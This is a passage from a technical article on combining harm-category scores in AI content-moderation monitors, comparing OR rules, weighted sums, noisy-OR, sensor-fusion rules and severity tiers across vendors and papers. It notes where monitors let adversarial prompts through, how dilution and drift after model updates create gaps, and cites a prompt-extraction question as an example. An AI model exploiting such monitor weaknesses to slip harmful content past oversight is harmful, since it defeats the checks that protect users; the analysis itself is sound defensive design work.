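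The drop in average F1 overstates how much worse the decision to block or allow becomes. At the new cutoffs, Baszta still flags 90.6% of the Gadzi Język prompts in at least one category. The average F1 also penalises it for naming the wrong category, and the earlier average included points for crime that Baszta earned almost automatically. Still, roughly one adversarial prompt in eleven now gets through, which is the tradeoff for having a monitor that can tell safe text from crime.

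It is harder to tell how much temperature scaling helped. On the 348 Gadzi Język prompts held out from the first fit, average F1 was 0.493 with a cutoff of 0.5 everywhere, 0.603 with fitted cutoffs, and 0.699 with fitted temperatures and cutoffs. But scaling doesn't change the order of messages within a category, so a fine enough search over cutoffs alone could have produced the same decisions. The extra gain must come from which cutoffs the search happened to select. The 95% interval around 0.699 runs from 0.493 to 0.797, so the extra gain may also be noise.

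The scaling had mixed effects on the probabilities themselves. It lowered the average squared error of the scores from 0.075 to 0.068 but raised the expected calibration error from 0.092 to 0.107. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* also used a single temperature, but there the calibration error fell. A fit that helps on one kind of data may not help on another, so a developer who plans to use cost-based cutoffs should check calibration on the application's own traffic.

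### Categories with few examples

Only four prompts in Gadzi Język are vulgar. In one of the splits Górski and colleagues used, three of these prompts were in the test set, which left one for choosing the vulgarity cutoff. Even a few dozen examples give only a rough estimate. With about 30 examples per class, Srivastava and Paul put the uncertainty in their detection rates at ±19 percentage points, and they calculate that reducing it to ±10 points would take at least 97 examples per class.

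A cutoff chosen from so few examples can be extreme by luck. If the highest-scoring message happens to be a violation, a cutoff that flags only that message may have the best F1 in the sample. Lipton and colleagues analyse this for a classifier with no real information. When the category covers 1% of messages, the risk of choosing a cutoff that is far too high persists until the sample has about 9,900 messages. When it covers 0.1%, the risk persists until the sample has almost a million.

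For rare categories, a false-positive budget is often more practical because harmless messages are plentiful. It limits how many harmless messages the category blocks, but does not measure how much harm the category catches. Measuring that still requires some labelled violations, even if there are too few to fit a cutoff.

### After the model changes

Well-chosen cutoffs can stop working when the underlying model changes. Shire and Kim studied simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect harmful prompts. They set each cutoff to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a later release or training stage without changing the classifier or cutoff. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, with the largest rise from 1.01% to 15.12%.

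In one comparison, the error went the other way. After Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to version 0.2, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, but the detection rate also fell, from 74% to 37%, a drop that users would be unlikely to complain about.

The ranking of harmful above harmless prompts barely changed in any of the 18 comparisons, and a check based on ranking did not flag a problem. A developer has to measure the error rates at the cutoff in use. In nine comparisons, Shire and Kim tested choosing a new cutoff from harmless prompts, which required no new labels and brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

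An update to the language model changes what these classifiers read. OpenAI's moderation model reads the message itself, but upgrading the moderation model can still shift its scores, which is why OpenAI warns about recalibration. The code samples in OpenAI's guide request "omni-moderation-latest", which presumably points to the newest version, so the scores could shift even if the developer's code doesn't change.

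A developer with 13 separate cutoffs has to check all of them after each upgrade. A stored set of harmless messages is enough to reset each cutoff to its false-positive budget. To check that each category still detects violations, the developer also needs labelled violations from every category, including the rare ones.

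## Adding scores together with weights

The threat, C, gets past the OR rule because its scores are all near misses and the rule tests them one at a time. A developer who wants several moderate scores to count for more than one can first combine them into a single number and then apply one cutoff. Three formulas do this for scores s₁ to s_K:

- The plain average is (s₁ + … + s_K) / K.
- The weighted sum is w₁s₁ + … + w_Ks_K, where each weight w sets how much a category counts.
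- The noisy-OR is 1 − (1 − s₁) × … × (1 − s_K), which is the chance of at least one violation if the scores are true probabilities of independent events.

The table applies them to the five invented messages, with weights of 0.1 for violence, 0.2 for self-harm, 0.2 for hate and 0.5 for weapons.

| Message | Right decision | Average | Weighted sum | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fight scene | Allow | 0.195 | 0.103 | 0.678 |
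| B: weapons request | Block | 0.200 | 0.368 | 0.735 |
| C: threat | Block | 0.325 | 0.248 | 0.806 |
| D: ordinary question | Allow | 0.058 | 0.042 | 0.212 |
| E: hateful post | Block | 0.238 | 0.191 | 0.905 |

With a cutoff of 0.2, the weighted sum blocks C but allows E, a near-certain violation. The noisy-OR with a cutoff of 0.7 and the average with a cutoff of 0.2 both get all five right, but the averages for the fight scene and the weapons request are only 0.005 apart.

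### How an average dilutes a high score

In a plain average over K categories, a score of 1 in a single category contributes only 1/K. OpenAI's war-film frame scores 0.860 for violence, but its average over the 13 categories is about 0.10. Because unrelated categories lower the average, the cutoff must fall as categories are added. A low cutoff also catches messages that score a little in every category.

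Mozilla.ai offers averaging as an option in any-guardrail, a software library that can call Microsoft's content filter. According to the library's *Azure Content Safety* page, the filter grades hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence from 0 to 7. The library compares either the highest grade (the default) or the average with a threshold, which is 2 by default. If a developer switches to the average and leaves the threshold at 2, no category can block a text by itself. A text with the worst possible grade for hate and zero for the rest averages 7/4, or 1.75, and passes.

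The output would also look contradictory. The library marks a category as triggered when that category's grade reaches the threshold, so it would report hate as triggered and the text as valid. Lowering the threshold to 1 would let a single grade of 4 block the text again, but four grades of 1 would also block it.

### Categories that can never block alone

A weighted sum lets a developer protect the important categories from this dilution, but the other categories then count for less. If every other score is zero, category i causes a block only when wᵢsᵢ reaches the cutoff t, so sᵢ must be at least t / wᵢ. No score exceeds 1, so a category whose weight is below the cutoff can never cause a block on its own.

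In the example, a weapons score of 0.4 is enough to block a message on its own. Self-harm and hate have weights equal to the cutoff, so either would need the maximum score of 1 to block alone. Violence would need a score of 2, so even a message that is certain to be a violent threat passes if it scores near zero elsewhere. E's scores outside hate contribute 0.011, so it would have needed a hate score of 0.945 to be blocked.

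A cutoff of 0.15 would give the right decision on all five messages. Hate or self-harm could then block a message alone with a score of 0.75, but violence still couldn't. When the weights for K categories add up to 1, the smallest weight is at most 1/K, so every category can block alone only if the cutoff is 1/K or lower. With 14 equally weighted categories, the cutoff would have to be about 0.07 or lower, and a message scoring 0.08 in every category would be blocked.

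*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) gives a real case in which the two kinds of rule disagree. Five language models scored answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, and the median of the five scores was used for each kind. The weights run from 0.25 for informational harm, such as factual errors, down to 0.05 for epistemic harm, such as promoting pseudoscience. One answer diagnosed typhoid in a girl who had returned from Indonesia with a fever and a rash. It scored 0.60 for informational harm and at most 0.20 for any other kind, so its weighted sum was 0.24.

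Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa flag an answer when its highest score is at least 0.4, and they report the weighted sum only as a summary. Their rule flagged the typhoid answer, which the sum would have missed at the same cutoff. But the sum needs a lower cutoff, because no single harm could bring it to 0.4 with these weights. The flag may also have been wrong, since Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa point out that the girl's symptoms are the textbook presentation of typhoid.

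### When harms add up

The weighted sum is well justified if harms add. Suppose a violation in category i does harm hᵢ, a message that violates two categories does both harms, and blocking a message does harm r whether or not the message was harmful. If the scores are calibrated, the expected harm from allowing the message is h₁s₁ + … + h_Ks_K, which is a weighted sum of the scores with the harms as weights. Blocking is worthwhile when this sum is at least r.

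Adding weighted scores works even if the categories aren't independent, because the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values. But calibration matters, because if hate scores are half what they should be, the effect is the same as halving the weight for hate.

The earlier cutoff formula, r / (r + h), applies when blocking a real violation does no harm. If every block does harm r, a single category's cutoff becomes r / h. For weapons instructions 19 times as bad as a false refusal, the cutoff barely moves, from 0.05 to 0.053. For crude insults half as bad as a false refusal, it rises from 0.67 to 2, so the system never blocks on insults alone. A category that can't trigger a block alone is therefore not always a mistake, because blocking can do more harm than the violation.

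The same reading explains the mistake on E. The example's weights and cutoff imply that missing a weapons violation is 2.5 times as bad as a refusal, missing a hateful post is as bad as a refusal, and missing a violent threat is half as bad. A developer who thinks missing a hateful post is worse than a refusal should raise the hate weight. If that weight is 0.3, E scores 0.281 and the rule blocks it, while A rises only to 0.111.

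However, adding scores can count the same harm twice. For example, a post that insults one person may fall under both hate and harassment.

### At least one violation

A developer may only want to know whether a message breaks any rule. Under particular conditions, the noisy-OR gives the probability that it does. Judea Pearl described the noisy-OR in 1988, in work on probabilistic models of cause and effect. *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model* (Srinivas, 1993) explains it as an OR gate with unreliable inputs. Each active cause has its own probability of failing to produce the effect, and the effect is absent only if every active cause fails. Since the failures are independent, the probability that all of them fail is the product of their individual probabilities. A monitor uses each category's 1 − s as the failure probability.

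The noisy-OR is never lower than the highest score, so any single category that reaches the cutoff blocks the message. E's hate score of 0.90 is enough to block it. C's noisy-OR is 0.806 because the chance that it violates nothing is 0.58 × 0.60 × 0.62 × 0.90, or 0.194, and 1 − 0.194 = 0.806.

That last step assumes that the doubts about C are independent, which they may not be. For example, C may be either a real threat that violates several categories or a joke that violates none. All its scores would then reflect the same doubt, and the chance of a violation could be as low as 0.42, C's highest score. If scores are calibrated, the true chance of at least one violation is always between the highest score and the sum of the scores (or 1, if the sum is larger). That range is 0.62 to 0.78 for A but 0.42 to 1 for C, so the noisy-OR's 0.806 is only one possible value for C.

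Scores can rise and fall together across messages without breaking the assumption. In one set of answers that Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa tested, the scores for economic harm and harm to patients' autonomy had a correlation of 0.68. The assumption depends on whether the doubt that remains about a particular message is shared between categories.

A plain sum of probabilities is correct when the possibilities exclude each other. For example, *SIRF* (2026) presents a model for industrial content control that gives each item one label. Several labels belong to the same class, so the probability of the class is the sum of its labels' probabilities. This sum was better calibrated than the score the deployed system used. Harm categories rarely exclude each other, so a developer usually can't add their scores this way.

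The noisy-OR is also sensitive to small scores, which an OR rule ignores. A message that scores 0.05 in each of 14 categories gets a combined score of 0.51, and one that scores 0.09 in each gets 0.73, which is over the cutoff. If a monitor gives ordinary text 0.09 in each category when the real chance of harm is close to zero, the noisy-OR will block a lot of ordinary text.

### Counting the same violence twice

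Suppose the invented monitor gains a fifth category, graphic violence, and message A, the fight scene, scores 0.40 for it. The chance that A violates nothing falls from 0.322 to 0.322 × 0.60, or 0.193, so its noisy-OR score rises from 0.678 to 0.807. The rule now blocks a harmless message that it used to allow.

The scene hasn't changed, but the formula treats graphic violence as a separate way for it to break the rules. Graphic violence is a kind of violence, so any message that violates the subcategory also violates the parent, and the new score adds nothing to the chance of at least one violation. Changing the cutoff can't fix this. The weapons request has no graphic violence and stays at 0.735, so any cutoff high enough to allow the scene also allows the weapons request.

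OpenAI's 13 categories include seven such subcategories. For the war-film frame, combining the scores for violence (0.860) and graphic violence (0.377) gives 0.913. But if the scores are calibrated, the chance that the frame is violent is still 0.860.

The plain average also counts A's violence twice, and the new category gives every other category less weight. If the other messages score zero for graphic violence, A's average rises to 0.236 while B's falls to 0.160 and E's to 0.190. The fight scene now ranks above both the weapons request and the hateful post.

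One remedy is to take the highest score within each family of nested categories and apply the noisy-OR to the results, which returns A to 0.678. A weighted sum can keep both scores if the subcategory's weight covers only the extra harm. If ordinary violence has a harm of 2 and graphic violence has a harm of 3, the parent category's weight should be 2 and the subcategory's should be 1.

### Detectors that watch for the same thing

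Engineers who combine radars and other sensors have a well-known rule for adding up evidence, which Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived. Each sensor reports only yes or no, and the rule weights each report by the sensor's reliability. If detector i has detection rate dᵢ and false-positive rate aᵢ, the rule computes

the sum of ln(dᵢ / aᵢ) over detectors that fire, plus the sum of ln((1 − dᵢ) / (1 − aᵢ)) over detectors that don't.

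Each term is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the report is when the target is present than when it is absent. The system declares a target when the total reaches a cutoff. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes that the rule also needs the prior probabilities and the costs of errors. The cutoff is ln((1 − π) / (πλ)), where π is the share of harmful messages and λ is the cost ratio from Hu's formula.

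*Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) considers four sensors that each detect 95% of targets and raise false alarms 5% of the time. Requiring at least two of the four to fire cuts false alarms to 1.4% and raises detection to 99.95%. An OR rule, which requires only one to fire, would raise false alarms to 18.5%.

But the sensors all detect the same target, whereas each harm category covers a different kind of harm. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions under which the rule is optimal: fixed yes-or-no decisions, known error rates, and decisions that are independent once it is known whether the target is present. If each category fires at 0.5, messages A, B and E each trigger one category and C and D trigger none, so a two-of-four rule would allow all five. It would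 count the weapons detector's failure to fire as evidence that the hateful post is harmless.

Using realistic error rates for each category helps, but does not solve the problem. Suppose every harmful message belongs to one of four equally common categories, and each detector fires on all harmful messages in its own category and none in the others. Each also fires independently on 1% of harmless messages. Each detector therefore fires on 25% of all harmful messages. When only the hate detector fires, the formula treats that result as about 11 times as likely for a harmful message as for a harmless one, but the true ratio is about 26. The formula is too low because it counts the three detectors that did not fire as three separate pieces of evidence against harm, even though they never fire on hateful messages.

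*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the rule to detectors that aren't independent. The extended rule requires the correlations among every pair of detectors, every group of three, and so on up to the whole set. Fourteen categories have 16,369 such combinations, and a developer would need separate correlations for harmful and harmless messages.

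The rule also ignores near misses, because its inputs are only yes or no. All of C's scores are below 0.5, so the rule treats each one as a no. In their four-sensor example, Thomopoulos and colleagues calculate that combining the raw measurements instead could cut false alarms to 0.1% with detection at 99.98%. The rule suits several monitors that all judge the same harm better, though Karne found that such monitors' mistakes are often correlated too.

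### Sums and maximums on the same messages

*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) compared a maximum with a weighted sum of OpenAI's self-harm scores, using 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide that a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels of risk. The first method took the higher of the scores for self-harm and self-harm/intent. The second gave those scores weights of 0.50 and 0.35, and added self-harm/instructions with a weight of 0.15. Each method then used three cutoffs to assign each post a risk level.

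| Measure | Maximum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over the four levels | 0.504 | 0.494 |
| Average F1 over the four levels | 0.377 | 0.395 |
| Agreement with the psychiatrist, penalizing larger errors more | 0.567 | 0.604 |
| F1 for separating the two higher levels from the two lower | 0.850 | 0.860 |

The weighted sum does slightly better on three of the four measures. The difference is 0.01 in the last row, which is the measure closest to a decision to block or allow. About 65% of the posts are in the two higher levels, so calling every post high-risk would give an F1 of 0.787.

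This is weak evidence for adding scores in general. Krishnan and colleagues set the weights and cutoffs by hand, and the sum used a score that the maximum did not. Every post came from a forum about suicide, so the test doesn't measure how often either method would flag ordinary messages. The score for self-harm/instructions barely differed between the levels. The two scores with the most weight both relate to how much danger the writer is in, so adding them makes more sense than adding a hate score to a weapons score.

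Two ways of summarizing scores across different kinds of harm can rank the same sets of answers in opposite orders. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa tested answers to questions from PubMedQA, which draws on research abstracts, and MedMCQA, which draws on medical entrance exams. The average weighted sum was higher for PubMedQA (0.110) than for MedMCQA (0.067). But 2.9% of PubMedQA answers scored at least 0.4 for any harm, compared with 9.0% of MedMCQA answers. PubMedQA answers often scored a little for several harms, while most MedMCQA answers were clean and a few scored very high.

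Part of this reversal may come from comparing an average over all answers with a count of extreme ones. These two measures could differ even if both used the maximum. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa set the weights by expert judgement and had no labels from doctors, so their results can't show which ranking is closer to the real danger.

### Whether one harm can offset another

In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much a drop in one harm score offsets a rise in another. With the example's weights, a 0.10 drop in a message's weapons score offsets a 0.25 rise in its hate score. Someone who sees moderation as limiting total damage would want scores to combine this way, and would say that a message that might do three kinds of harm can be worse than one that might do only one.

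Others treat each line of a usage policy as binding by itself, as the OR rule does. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* adds a technical objection.

The 2026 paper grades each risk in a medical answer from 0 to 5 and takes the highest grade, because the grades rank risks but don't measure how much worse one is than another. Advice to stop taking insulin is a 5 and advice to try a saline rinse is a 1, but five suggestions to try a saline rinse don't add up to the harm of one suggestion to stop insulin. The paper reports the number of risks separately, so an answer with many problems still stands out.

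Combined scores are less contentious for deciding what a person should review first, since a queue needs a single order. Meta's *Bandits for Online Calibration* describes a system that merged many risk models into one ranking score for human review and gave priority to the more reliable models. Moderation API, a commercial service, offers one score across all of a customer's policies that "weights violations by impact", with illicit content above hate and hate above swearing. The company suggests using the score to sort review queues and to act automatically, for example by blocking content above 90% and sending anything else above 50% to review. It says a model produces the score but gives no formula, so a customer can't work out whether being certain that content violates one policy is always enough to block it.

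A developer can also combine the two approaches by blocking a message if any category reaches its own cutoff or if the weighted sum reaches a combined cutoff. The four category cutoffs from the previous section catch B and E, and the weighted sum with a cutoff of 0.2 catches B and C. Together they block all three harmful messages and allow A and D. However, the weighted sum adds false refusals, so a developer with a fixed limit on them has to raise the category cutoffs to compensate. Adding the sum is worthwhile only if enough harmful messages have scores like C's.

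## Ranking by severity

A weighted sum gives each category one weight, so it treats a crude insult and a call for genocide alike if both score 0.9 for hate. Severity levels can separate them by grading how bad content is within its category, and these levels often determine whether a message is blocked. "Severity" can also refer to a ranking of categories, which determines which violation takes precedence when a message contains several. This ranking usually affects only which label or reply follows.

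### Why confidence is a poor guide to severity

In Google's example of the two robot sentences, the milder one may be more likely to be a violation. *BingoGuard* (2025) looked for the same mismatch between severity and probability in messages that were unsafe. For two existing monitors, LlamaGuard3 and MD-Judge, the average probability of an "unsafe" verdict did not rise steadily with severity. LlamaGuard3 averaged above 0.9 at every level, so the worst content could not score much higher than the rest. The paper attributes this to training on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, which contain no information about degree.

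*SEA-Guard* (2026) compared monitors' scores with human ratings in three bands: safe, sensitive and harmful. Scores from Qwen3Guard, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma overlapped substantially across the bands. The paper's own models separated the bands better, but every model had trouble with the sensitive one.

A developer who raises a confidence cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 to allow mild violations will instead allow violations the classifier is less sure about. Some of these may be severe but worded indirectly.

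The likelihood that content leads to real harm is a third quantity. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) combines it with worst-case severity on a four-level scale for grading unsafe replies. A moderate worst case counts as "low" if harm is unlikely and "moderate" if the likelihood is more than trivial. But a catastrophic, extremely unlikely harm fits both "negligible", which covers anything extremely unlikely, and "high", which covers any severe worst case. OpenAI used the scale to compare models, but a monitor that used it to block content would need a rule for such cases.

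### Azure blocks at medium

Azure's content filter grades content from 0 to 7, and Microsoft intends the grades to reflect the consequences of showing that content. Developers can request a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges neighbouring levels. The default policies for Azure OpenAI use the names safe, low, medium and high, and Microsoft's examples suggest that these match the four merged levels. Blocking at medium in any category would then mean blocking at 4 or above. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library is stricter, with a default threshold of 2 on the same kind of grades.

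This rule can correctly allow the fight scene, A. By Microsoft's definitions, violent scenes in fiction are low severity if they don't glorify or endorse violence, so A passes however high a probability of violence the monitor assigns it. Threats and requests for instructions for committing a violent act are medium, so the rule should block C and probably B. It should also block E if the post demeans a group, since that is medium severity for hate.

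That would give the right decision on all five messages, provided the model grades them correctly. Grading is now the hard part, because the model has to distinguish a novelist's scene from a real threat written as a story. The definitions don't always settle the grade either. Historical references to the Holocaust that don't endorse it are graded medium for violence, but violence-related terms in history and education are graded safe. A pupil's question about the Holocaust could fit either description, and the default setting would block it only if it were graded medium.

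### Google's two kinds of filter

Google offers Gemini through a developer API and through Google Cloud. The developer API blocks content based only on the probability that it is harmful, which it rates as negligible, low, medium or high. Google Cloud also scores severity, and its API can block based on probability alone or, by default, on both probability and severity.

According to the documentation, the threshold "block medium and above" blocks a reply when either its probability score or its severity score is medium or high. Taken literally, this makes the default method an OR rule over two measures of the same category. It would block a reply with low probability and high severity, which the developer API would allow at the threshold of the same name. The Google Cloud console, where developers can set the filters without writing code, uses only probability. One company could get different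 decisions from the same threshold depending on where its staff set it.

Suppose one reply is almost certainly a petty insult, and another has a small chance of being a grave threat. At the "high" threshold, a rule that blocks when either probability or severity is high would block both replies, the first for its probability and the second for its severity. A rule that required both scores to be high would allow both replies. The cost-based cutoffs described earlier avoid these extremes because the probability needed for a block falls as the harm grows.

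Google Cloud's sample code prompts Gemini to be as mean as possible and list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. Many people would find this harmless, but the reply in the sample output scores 0.72 for the probability of harassment and 0.31 for its severity. Google rates both scores as medium, so the strictest threshold blocks the reply.

Both services leave the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so these settings have no effect unless a developer turns the filters on.

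### A middle tier for disputed content

Qwen3Guard, a monitor from Alibaba's Qwen team, sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calls these severity levels, but defines content as controversial when its harmfulness depends on the context or the application. The monitor counts controversial messages as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

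The team's labelling method confirms that the middle tier measures disagreement. They split the training data in two and trained a pair of models on each half, changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples so that one model leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen. If the two models disagreed about a message, the team labelled it "controversial". A larger model later helped correct errors in the labels.

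A mild insult that clearly breaks the rules can be labeled unsafe, while a graphic account of a massacre can be labeled controversial because some applications would permit it. The controversial tier is still useful because developers most need a choice about disputed messages. But switching from strict to loose mode permits the most disputed messages, which are not necessarily the least harmful. Which mode scores better varies by benchmark.

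### When a ranking only picks the label

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested general-purpose models on 4,000 Bluesky posts. In one setup, the models learned from examples of earlier moderation decisions. Examples for every label would not fit in an open-weight model's memory, so the researchers divided the nine harm labels among three separate calls:

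- The sexual group covers porn, sexual content, sexual cartoons and nudity.
- The graphic group covers graphic media and self-harm.
- The hostile group covers intolerance, rudeness and threats.

Each call returns one of its own harm labels, "safe", or "other". If any call returns a harm label, the system flags the post and keeps the most severe label. If none does but at least one returns "other", the system flags the post as otherwise unsafe.

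The system flags a post if any of the three calls returns a label other than "safe". If a post pairs a nude photograph with a written threat, and the calls return "nudity", "safe" and "threat", the system flags it whether "nudity" or "threat" ranks higher. Reversing the whole ranking would change many labels but not which posts the system flags.

The ranking follows the numbering of the labels, from porn at 1 to threat at 9, and has little to do with harm. The notation doesn't make clear whether low or high numbers take priority. If low numbers do, nudity outranks a threat, and if high numbers do, rudeness outranks self-harm.

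Splitting the task this way may still have affected how much the models flagged. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Gemma 4 caught 67% of the unsafe ones when it read the full written policy in one call and 92% in this setup, while its precision fell from 42% to 31%. Flagging a post when any of three calls flags it would raise recall and lower precision, but the changes could also come from giving the model examples instead of detailed rules. Only about 27 of the posts were unsafe, so the difference in detection is about seven posts.

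In the same study, a monitor called Shieldstral scored each post separately for ten labels. If any score reached 0.5, the post got the label with the highest score. The label depended on confidence, so a post that was certainly rude and probably threatening would be labelled rude.

The choice of label matters when different violations call for different actions. Bluesky's guidelines allow consensual adult content behind a suitable label but prohibit threats. If a system kept only the top label and ranked nudity above threats, it could put a post containing both behind a warning instead of removing it. A system can avoid this by keeping every label and applying the strictest action that any of them requires.

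### A benchmark with three definitions of harmful

*FlexGuard* introduces FlexBench, a benchmark that tests how well a monitor performs when a developer becomes stricter or more lenient. The usual test can't measure this because it has only one right answer for each message. FlexBench rates the severity of each item as benign, low, moderate, high or extreme, and the right answer depends on which of three regimes applies. The strict regime allows only benign items, the moderate regime also allows low-severity ones, and the loose regime also allows moderate-severity ones.

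The test set has 4,000 items, half of them user prompts and half of them prompts with a model's reply. Each half contains 1,000 benign items and 250 from each of the other tiers, across seven risk categories.

FlexGuard, the monitor in the same paper, assigns 20 points of its 0-to-100 risk score to each tier. Its rubric scores every category separately and keeps the highest score. Comparing that score with one cutoff is an OR rule with a shared cutoff, applied to severity instead of confidence. A score of 70 doesn't mean a 70% chance of harm, although the paper calls the score calibrated.

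The table shows F1, in percent, for several monitors. FlexGuard used fixed cutoffs of 20, 40 and 60, and GPT-5 received written instructions. For the other monitors, the researchers tuned cutoffs for each regime on 400 separate items. The last row shows the F1 for flagging every item.

| Monitor | Prompts, strict | Prompts, moderate | Prompts, loose | Replies, strict | Replies, moderate | Replies, loose |
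|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| FlexGuard, fixed | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| BingoGuard-8B | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 74.8 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Flag everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 falls by 19.2%, from 83.0 in the strict regime to 67.1 in the loose one. FlexGuard's falls by 6.8% with tuned cutoffs. On replies, the largest drops are 14.8% for Qwen3Guard, 8.3% for FlexGuard and 4.5% for BingoGuard. FlexGuard is more accurate than BingoGuard on replies, but its performance varies more between regimes.

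Part of the drop on prompts occurs because F1 depends on how common harm is, and half the items are harmful in the strict regime but only a quarter are in the loose one. If a monitor caught 85% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 15% of harmless ones in both regimes, its F1 would still fall from 0.85 to 0.74, a drop of 13%. The mix of items can't explain everything, because Qwen3Guard does worst on replies in the strict regime, where harmful items are most common and where it must miss many of the milder violations.

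Some of the comparisons are also unfair to the other monitors. WildGuard has an F1 of 54.55 on replies in the moderate regime, exactly what it would get by flagging everything. Its ordinary yes-or-no verdicts score 77.54 on the same items, so the tuning seems to have produced a useless cutoff. The paper prints identical instructions for GPT-5 to judge prompts in the strict and moderate regimes, so GPT-5 could hardly have adapted to the change. The paper also reports that FlexGuard leads GPT-5 by 9.64% on replies, but the averages in its results imply 3.7%.

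One of FlexGuard's two settings still has the highest F1 in each of the six columns. FlexGuard also learned from the rubric that defines the benchmark's tiers, an advantage most of its competitors lacked.

### How FlexGuard learned its scores

To create training data, the researchers had a language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, score messages from two public datasets by the rubric. They then rescaled the scores to agree with the datasets' own labels, using the range 0 to 40 for messages labeled safe and 40 to 100 for messages labeled unsafe. A raw score of 50 became 20 for a message labeled safe and 70 for one labeled unsafe.

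Most of the improvement came from the rubric scores. The same base model, trained only on safe and unsafe labels, averaged an F1 of 64.3 on prompts across the three regimes. Training it on a continuous score made up from those same labels gave 64.6. Training it on the adjusted rubric scores gave 77.9, and a further stage of training raised this to 81.8. A finer scale evidently adds little unless the training data includes information about which messages are worse.

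The rubric's labels are less certain than a 100-point scale suggests. Doubao-1.6-Pro agreed with human annotators on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of replies. The paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with each other. The model and the annotators agreed much more closely on order, with rank correlations of 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for replies. Many disagreements may therefore be between neighbouring tiers. Such disagreements change a decision only when the cutoff lies between the two tiers.

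The arithmetic can be loose. In the paper's worked example, FlexGuard scored a reply describing torture methods at 94: a base of 80, plus 8 for concentration, 3 for risk factors and 3 because the theme took up most of the text. But the rubric has no base of 80, and its top level starts at 90, which would have brought the total to 104. The reply belongs in the extreme tier either way, but the exact score means little.

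### What the levels can't support

Like the medical risk grades in the previous section, severity levels have an order but no fixed distances between them, so their average depends on which number is assigned to each level.

Suppose message X scores high in one category and safe in another, while message Y scores medium in both. If safe, low, medium and high are 0, 1, 2 and 3, X averages 1.5 and Y averages 2, so Y looks worse. If high is 10 instead, X averages 5 while Y still averages 2, so X looks worse. Both numberings put the levels in the right order. A rule that blocks at medium in any category blocks X and Y under either numbering.

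The same problem arises when software turns named tiers into numbers. Mozilla.ai's documentation page for *Qwen3Guard* lists risk scores of 0 for safe, 0.5 for controversial and 1 for unsafe. A conversation with equal numbers of safe and unsafe messages would average 0.5, the same as one in which every message was controversial. The library's own decision uses the named tier, so the problem affects only developers who do arithmetic with the scores.

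Taking the highest level requires no assumption about how far apart the levels are, but it does assume that equal levels in different categories are equally bad. Azure's examples make that hard to believe, since "Medium" includes a sentence about two people climaxing together, a claim that old people shouldn't be hired, and advice to travel to another city and shoot a stranger.

Setting a separate threshold for each category requires only that the levels within each category are in the right order. A developer could block violence at medium and sexual content at high without deciding how the two scales compare. Using "medium" for every category is also a choice of thresholds, though developers who keep the default may not realise they have made it.

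### Whether a shared rubric makes levels comparable

Using the same rubric for every category might make severity levels comparable. FlexBench tries this by basing its tiers on shared dimensions such as how clear the intent is, how complete the described action is, and how far the harm extends. The training results suggest that such a rubric helps a monitor grade messages more consistently.

The rubric's examples show why consistent grading isn't enough to rank harms by severity. A step-by-step plan for a knife attack should score 90 to 100, while the question "What is your prompt?", which the rubric classifies as an attempt to steal a model's secrets, should score 95 to 100. Being angry enough to want to hit someone scores 25 to 30, the same as getting a film's box-office takings slightly wrong. For user prompts, the top level for sexual content includes both requests for pornography and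 requests for sexual content about minors.

Each score may be reasonable within its category, since the request for the prompt and the knife plan are both direct and complete attempts of their kind. But the shared dimensions mostly measure how explicit and complete a violation is, and a minor violation can be complete and still be far less harmful than an incomplete major one.

FlexBench can't show whether people would accept these equivalences, because its annotators followed the rubric that contains them. A better test would be to show people pairs of messages that have the same score but come from different categories, and ask which is worse. If people consistently judged the knife plan worse than the question about the prompt, the two categories should not share a cutoff.

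Setting a separate cutoff for each category would help, but this is hard with FlexGuard because it gives only one risk score even when it lists several categories for a message. If it labels a message "violence, jailbreak" with a score of 75, a developer who wants to be lenient about jailbreaks can't be sure which category the 75 reflects.

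## Learning the combination from data

In the methods described so far, a person chooses the weights, the severity thresholds and most of the cutoffs. A developer with enough labelled messages can instead train a model to combine the scores. That model can be a few fitted weights, a network that encodes how the categories relate to each other, or a language model that reads the message and outputs the decision to block or allow.

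### Fitting a small model to the scores

Logistic regression is the usual place to start. It estimates the probability p that a message is harmful from the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁s₁ + … + w_Ks_K,

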